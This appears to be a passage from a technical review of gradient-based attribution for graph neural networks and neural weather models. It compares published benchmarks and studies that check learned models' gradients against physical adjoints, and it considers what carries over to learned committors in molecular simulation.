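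*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) removes the 20 percent of atoms with the largest gradients, together with their bonds, and compares the effect with that of removing random atoms. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the prediction changes when the chosen atoms are removed and stays the same when only those atoms are kept. The table shows how much higher gradient-based selection scores than random selection.

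| Network | Tox21 (toxicity) | ChemHIV |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 59.9 | 2.6 |
| Graph attention network | 48.5 | 9.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 57.0 | 2.4 |

The same method is far better than chance on one dataset and barely better on the other. The predictions for ChemHIV may depend on many atoms at once, or removing random atoms may disturb them almost as much as removing the ones the method picks. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

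Random removal is also an imperfect control for gradients. If large gradients tend to occur at well-connected atoms, removing the top-ranked atoms breaks a molecule into more pieces than removing random ones. The resulting graph looks less like a real molecule, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would remove random atoms with the same number of bonds as the top-ranked ones.

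Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reduce the problem for features by replacing values with those of a real node or edge that has a different prediction, instead of deleting them. They replace the features one by one, in order of importance. Their score, pertinence, is the fraction of times the output falls further than it does with a random order. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count as failures.

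| Task | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Node regression | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Edge classification | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Edge regression | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In this test, the plain gradient does only slightly better than chance, and multiplying it by the input improves the result a lot. The two methods did almost equally well in the molecular benchmark of Proszewska and colleagues. That benchmark uses one score per atom, so it doesn't matter which of an atom's features has the large gradient, whereas pertinence depends on the order of the individual features.

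Replacing feature values with those of a reference node puts the plain gradient at a disadvantage when most features are zero. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the features record which words each paper contains. The gradient can be large for an absent word, because adding it would change the prediction. But if the reference paper lacks the word too, replacing the value does nothing. Gradient times input avoids these useless replacements by giving every absent word a score of zero. The plain gradient needed about 50 replacements on average to change a node's predicted class, twice as many as gradient times input.

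Replacing values only partly fixes the problem, because real values can still form an unrealistic combination. Nerini and colleagues also delete edges when they test edge scores, so the original objection still applies to those scores. Retraining the network on the damaged graphs makes them familiar, but the result then describes the retrained network rather than the original. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) instead judges explanations by how much they help with data unlike the training set.

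In the hand-set networks of *WOMBAT*, setting all of a node's features to zero gives exactly the same output as removing the node, because a node with all-zero features can neither send nor receive messages. Few trained networks have this property.

### Predicting the effect of deletion from gradients

Sometimes the goal is to measure the effect of deleting a node, for example when a user asks to be removed from a social network. This effect can be defined as the total change in the predictions for all the other nodes. Computing it directly requires running the model separately for every node deleted, which is slow for a large graph.

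NORA, a method from 2024, uses gradients to estimate the effect of deleting each node. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to find influential parts of a graph without deleting each node in turn. NORA's estimate combines gradients with the node's number of neighbours relative to the graph's average. It also contains several constants that the user chooses, so it may match true deletion well on one graph but not on another.

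The two-layer averaging network on the path a–b–c, with inputs of 1, 0 and 4, shows why the gradient alone isn't enough. The table compares three measures of how much each node affects the final values of the other two.

| Node | Derivative | Derivative × value | Change after true deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| b | **0.83** | 0 | **2.25** |
| c | 0.44 | **1.78** | 1.47 |

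Node b holds the value 0, so multiplying the derivative by the value gives b a score of 0. But deleting b also removes both edges. Nodes a and c then have no neighbours to average with, and c's final value rises from 1.83 to 4. The derivative alone ranks b first, as true deletion does, but only because b has the most neighbours. It gives a and c the same score, although deleting c has almost twice the effect of deleting a.

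Deleting a node changes the edges and the number of values in each average, but a derivative with respect to node features reflects neither change. This is a good reason for NORA to take the number of neighbours into account. Small molecules need no approximation, because deleting each of ten atoms in turn takes only ten extra runs of the model.

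## Does an accurate model have correct gradients?

"Atom 7 matters" can mean that the network's output responds to atom 7, or that the transition itself depends on it. A correctly computed gradient supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if the network's gradient also matches that of the true function. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this match, because most training compares the network's outputs with target values and does not compare gradients.

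Suppose the true function is $f=x_1+0.5x_2$ and a network has learned

$$\hat f = x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.001\sin(2000x_2).$$

The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.001, but its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $0.5+2\cos(2000x_2)$, which varies between −1.5 and 2.5. The mean absolute value of this derivative is 1.31, so an averaged score ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ has twice the effect. More test data would not reveal the problem, because the prediction error is tiny everywhere.

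Prediction errors therefore can't show whether a trained network contains such ripples, or whether redundant inputs have left its gradient arbitrary. Checking for either problem requires a second source for the true gradient, which weather science has.

### The adjoint of a weather model

A physical weather model calculates the future state of the atmosphere from the present one with the equations of motion. Its tangent-linear model carries a small change in the present state forward in time, and its adjoint carries a gradient backward:

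$$\delta\mathbf{x}_t = M\,\delta\mathbf{x}_0, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\mathbf{x}_0}=M^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\mathbf{x}_t}$$

Here *M* is the Jacobian of the forecast, and *J* is a single number taken from the forecast, such as tomorrow's temperature in one city. If the wind blows from A to B, the temperature at B in six hours might be 0.9 times the present temperature at A plus 0.1 times that at B. The adjoint then gives a sensitivity of 0.9 at A, which is upwind, and 0.1 at B. According to Errico's *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (1997), sensitivity analysis is the principal use of adjoints.

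Writing the adjoint of a physical model takes a lot of work, but backpropagation provides a neural network's adjoint automatically. In *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues therefore train networks to imitate parts of a physical model and differentiate the networks instead. This works only if an accurate imitation also has accurate derivatives.

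### GraphCast and NeuralGCM against a physical model

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, preprint 2024; final version in *Geophysical Research Letters*, 2026) tested whether accurate models have correct gradients, using whole forecasting models. It compared the physical model MPAS-A with GraphCast, which is a GNN, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks.

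In an initial check of the calculation, GraphCast's tangent-linear model and adjoint agreed to 15 digits, so any strange features in the gradient come from what GraphCast learned, not from a programming error.

The target was the temperature at one point in the jet stream, a band of strong wind about 10 kilometres up. The adjoints show how this temperature depends on the state of the atmosphere six hours earlier.

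| Sensitivity to | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | wave pattern upwind | only at the target point |
| West–east wind | smooth pattern upwind | similar but noisier, with a spike at the target point |
| Humidity | weak pattern upwind | about ten times stronger, with a spike at the target point |

The spike is physically implausible because the air at the target point moves away within six hours. A likely cause is that GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state, so a disturbance stays in place unless the network learns to cancel it. Real weather rarely contains a disturbance at a single grid point, so the network gets little training signal to cancel one.

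NeuralGCM's sensitivities had a plausible upwind pattern, but they were also noisy at various heights, especially for temperature. Tian and colleagues attribute the noise to NeuralGCM's neural networks.

This is good evidence that a GNN can forecast well and still have wrong gradients, but it covers only one date, one location and one forecast length. The humidity comparison is also uneven because MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out clouds and convection, through which humidity affects temperature. Part of the tenfold difference may therefore reflect real physics rather than an error in the GNN.

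*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a much closer match, from a 2025 study of the storm Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues. The output was the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. A neural weather model and the adjoint of a physical model both traced the storm's intensification to the same narrow filament of moist air. The neural model's map was smoother, but the patterns for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind were very similar. The closer match could be due to the architecture, since the network was not a GNN, or to the storm or the choice of output.

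### Four accurate networks for the same fluid

Two weather models that differ in resolution and physics may have different gradients even if neither is wrong. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a single simulated fluid, a two-dimensional layer that is hot at the bottom and cold at the top, so warm plumes rise through it. The same equations supply the training data and the exact adjoint.

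They trained four networks on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. None is a message-passing GNN. All four forecast well, with relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps. The researchers then took the gradient of the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead, and compared it with the adjoint's gradient in two ways:

$$E=\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{g}}-\mathbf{g}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert},\qquad C=\frac{\hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{g}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

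The relative error *E* is 0 for a perfect match. The cosine similarity *C* ignores overall size and is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradient | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

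Three of the four networks have a relative gradient error above 1, the error that a gradient of zero everywhere would have. The second-best forecaster's gradient is no more accurate than the worst forecaster's. The adjoint sensitivity forms a continuous band along the path of a plume that later enters the target region. Swin Transformer's gradient has scattered patches of mixed sign, and it is too strong near the target and too weak along much of the path. Taking norms would remove the sign errors, but the largest values would still be in the wrong places.

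Chen and colleagues also perturbed the starting states and reran the networks. Each network responded much as its own gradient predicted, but not as the fluid did. Only the comparison with the adjoint revealed that the gradients were wrong about the physics.

For El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, no trusted adjoint is available. Chen and colleagues instead averaged a forecasting network's gradients over 11 events and checked them in three indirect ways. The pattern held when they left out any one event, the gradients predicted the network's response to larger changes, and the regions they highlighted fit known mechanisms. For example, the forecast made nine months ahead responds to warm water in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds. The first two checks concern only the network. The third also concerns the real ocean, but Chen and colleagues describe it as consistency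 with established dynamics, not direct validation.

### Where forecasts are best, gradients can be worst

Higgs and colleagues use an even simpler system with an exact answer, the Lorenz-63 equations. These equations describe three variables whose path circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. A small network predicted the state a short time ahead with an error of 0.67 percent.

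The study tests sensitivity and attribution methods separately. For each family, it calculates reference scores by putting the exact derivative from the equations into the method's own formula. These are the scores the method would give for a perfect network. The sizes of each method's scores correlated with its own reference at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Correlations with another family's reference were between 0.19 and 0.33. A gradient and a gradient times input therefore disagree mostly because they measure different things, and they would disagree even if the network had learned the equations perfectly.

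The gradients matched those of the equations best in the corridor between the lobes, where a small shift determines which lobe comes next and forecast errors tend to be larger. Inside the lobes, the forecasts were better but the gradients were less accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that disturbances grow slowly there, so networks with many different wrong derivatives can still forecast well.

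Part of this pattern may come from the measure of agreement, which compares directions. Disturbances in the corridor stretch mainly along one direction, so a network that gets this direction right scores well. Forecast error was also only weakly correlated with this stretching (rank correlation 0.23). The result still shows that low error in a region is poor evidence that the gradient there is correct.

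### From sensitivity to impact

Weather centres also use adjoints to rank observations, which is similar to ranking nodes. Forecast sensitivity to observations is the gradient of a forecast quantity, often the forecast error, with respect to each observation. An observation that matches the previous forecast changes nothing, however high its sensitivity, so meteorologists calculate an observation's impact by multiplying the gradient by the observation's departure from that forecast.

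Let $e(\mathbf{x})$ be the squared error of the next forecast when it starts from $\mathbf{x}$. If $\mathbf{x}_b$ contains the values that the previous forecast predicted and $\mathbf{x}_a$ the values actually observed, then

$$e(\mathbf{x}_a)-e(\mathbf{x}_b)\approx(\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b)\cdot\tfrac12\bigl[\nabla e(\mathbf{x}_b)+\nabla e(\mathbf{x}_a)\bigr].$$

For example, suppose the previous forecast predicts 10 °C at a station, but the thermometer reads 12 °C. The model's next forecast is half the starting value, and the correct answer is 6.5 °C. Starting from 10 gives a squared error of $(5-6.5)^2=2.25$, and starting from 12 gives $(6-6.5)^2=0.25$. The gradients of the error at these two starting values are −1.5 and −0.5, which average −1. Multiplying this average by 2, the difference between the reading and the forecast, gives −2, exactly the change in error. The negative sign means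 that using the observation reduced the error.

Each observation has its own term in the sum, which can be large despite a low sensitivity if the observation is far from the previous forecast. The formula is a two-point version of Integrated Gradients, with the previous forecast as the baseline.

In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) apply it to GraphDOP, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that learns directly from satellite and ground observations. The model uses graph attention to read in the observations, then a transformer, then graph attention again to produce predictions.

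Its gradients look physically sensible in individual cases. A 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, depends mostly on satellite readings to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. This pattern was faint early in training and clear at the end. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the one-day forecast is sensitive to an area just west of Ireland, and the two- and three-day forecasts to areas farther west, around the low-pressure systems.

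The rankings averaged over two months are also plausible:

- **Type of data.** Most types of observation reduce the error of the 12-hour forecast. Two satellite channels increase it, and both mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, which may be hard for the model to separate.
- **Location.** Surface pressure readings have more impact over the oceans, where they are scarce, than over Europe and the United States.
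- **Height.** To predict the temperature or wind at a given height, GraphDOP relies mainly on weather-balloon measurements of the same quantity at the same height.
- **Forecast length.** For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up near the Antarctic coast, balloon measurements matter slightly more than satellite data one day ahead. Four days ahead, satellite data matter far more.

These results are encouraging, but Laloyaux and colleagues did not compare the gradients with a physical adjoint or confirm the observations' impact by removing them. They also warn that model errors distort the ranking. GraphDOP is slightly too cold over northern Canada, so an observation colder than its forecast is more likely to count as harmful even if it is accurate.

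Noise also affects average impacts less than average norms, because impacts have signs and positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose one input has a true gradient of 1 and another has a true gradient of 0, and the network adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 to both gradients. Over 10,000 cases, the signed averages are about 1 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.05. The mean absolute values are 4.07 and 3.99, so the difference nearly disappears. A sensible ranking by average impact therefore does not show that a ranking by average norm would be sensible too.

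*Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025) comes closer to the node sensitivity score by averaging gradient magnitudes over three years. It uses a convolutional network and measures how the forecast error in a band around 45° N depends on the initial state. The eight-day error responds strongly to sea surface temperatures off the eastern coasts of Asia and North America, where warm currents meet cold water, and only weakly to those in the tropical oceans.

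As a check, Perkan and colleagues pushed the model's tropical atmosphere towards the observed weather during the forecast, and the error in the middle latitudes hardly fell. This agrees with the low tropical sensitivity to sea temperature. It agrees less well with the humidity gradients, which show a clear response to the tropics. The team suggests that stronger influences from elsewhere outweigh this response.

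### Does a correction help a second model?

Using a model's gradients to adjust the initial atmospheric state can improve its forecasts without making that state more accurate. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, build on their earlier experiments, which used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the initial state until the forecast matched the later weather. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's average ten-day error by 86 percent, but when they were given to another neural model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

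In the new study, the researchers accepted a change to the initial state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Changes that helped only GraphCast went into its weights instead. The table shows the average error reduction from the adjusted initial states alone, over 36 dates.

| Accepted changes | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All that help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that help both | 31% | 21% |

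The changes that pass this test are more likely to be true of the atmosphere. But Vonich and Hakim caution that both models may share errors, including any errors in the reanalysis, the reconstruction of past weather treated as the truth.

The same idea works for ranking atoms. If two different architectures trained on the same snapshots rank the same atoms highest, the ranking is less likely to come from a quirk of one network, though it could still come from a gap in the snapshots.

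### What carries over to a learned committor

A committor network has the same weakness as a weather model if it is trained only on values, such as the outcomes of trajectories launched from each structure. The networks of Kang and colleagues are partly protected because their training loss includes the squared gradient. Suppose the true committor rises along one coordinate with a slope of 1, and a network adds the ripple $0.001\sin(2000x)$. A loss based on values would barely change, but the mean squared slope rises from 1 to 3, so this part of the loss triples and strongly penalizes the ripple.

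The loss gives only limited protection because it penalises large gradients without comparing them with correct ones. Minimising it gives the true committor only if the assumptions behind the functional hold, and it constrains gradients only at structures in the training data. If the simulation missed a route between the states, the gradients along that route can be wrong. Even a perfect gradient describes the simulated molecule, whose force field may differ from the real forces.

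The Lorenz-63 result probably applies here too, because training constrains the slopes only weakly in the stable states. Near the transition state, a wrong slope soon produces a wrong value. This is another reason to trust scores from the transition region more than scores from the whole dataset.

The step from sensitivity to impact only partly carries over, because a snapshot has no earlier forecast to compare an atom's position with. The closest equivalent to that difference is the atom's displacement between successive snapshots of a transition.

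Molecules also lack a ready-made adjoint for the committor, but for a few atoms, simulations can estimate the gradient directly. One can shift an atom by 0.1 Å in each direction along a line and estimate the committor by launching 1,000 trajectories from each of the two structures. If the true slope is 1 per ångström and the committor is near 1/2, the two estimates differ by about 0.2, with an uncertainty of about 0.022, which gives the slope to within 11 percent.

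Testing all 30 heavy-atom coordinates of alanine dipeptide at one structure would take 60,000 trajectories, but testing just a few high-ranked and low-ranked atoms would be informative. Stiff bonds are harder to test, because a shift of 0.1 Å strains them too much and a shift of 0.01 Å needs 100 times as many trajectories for the same precision.
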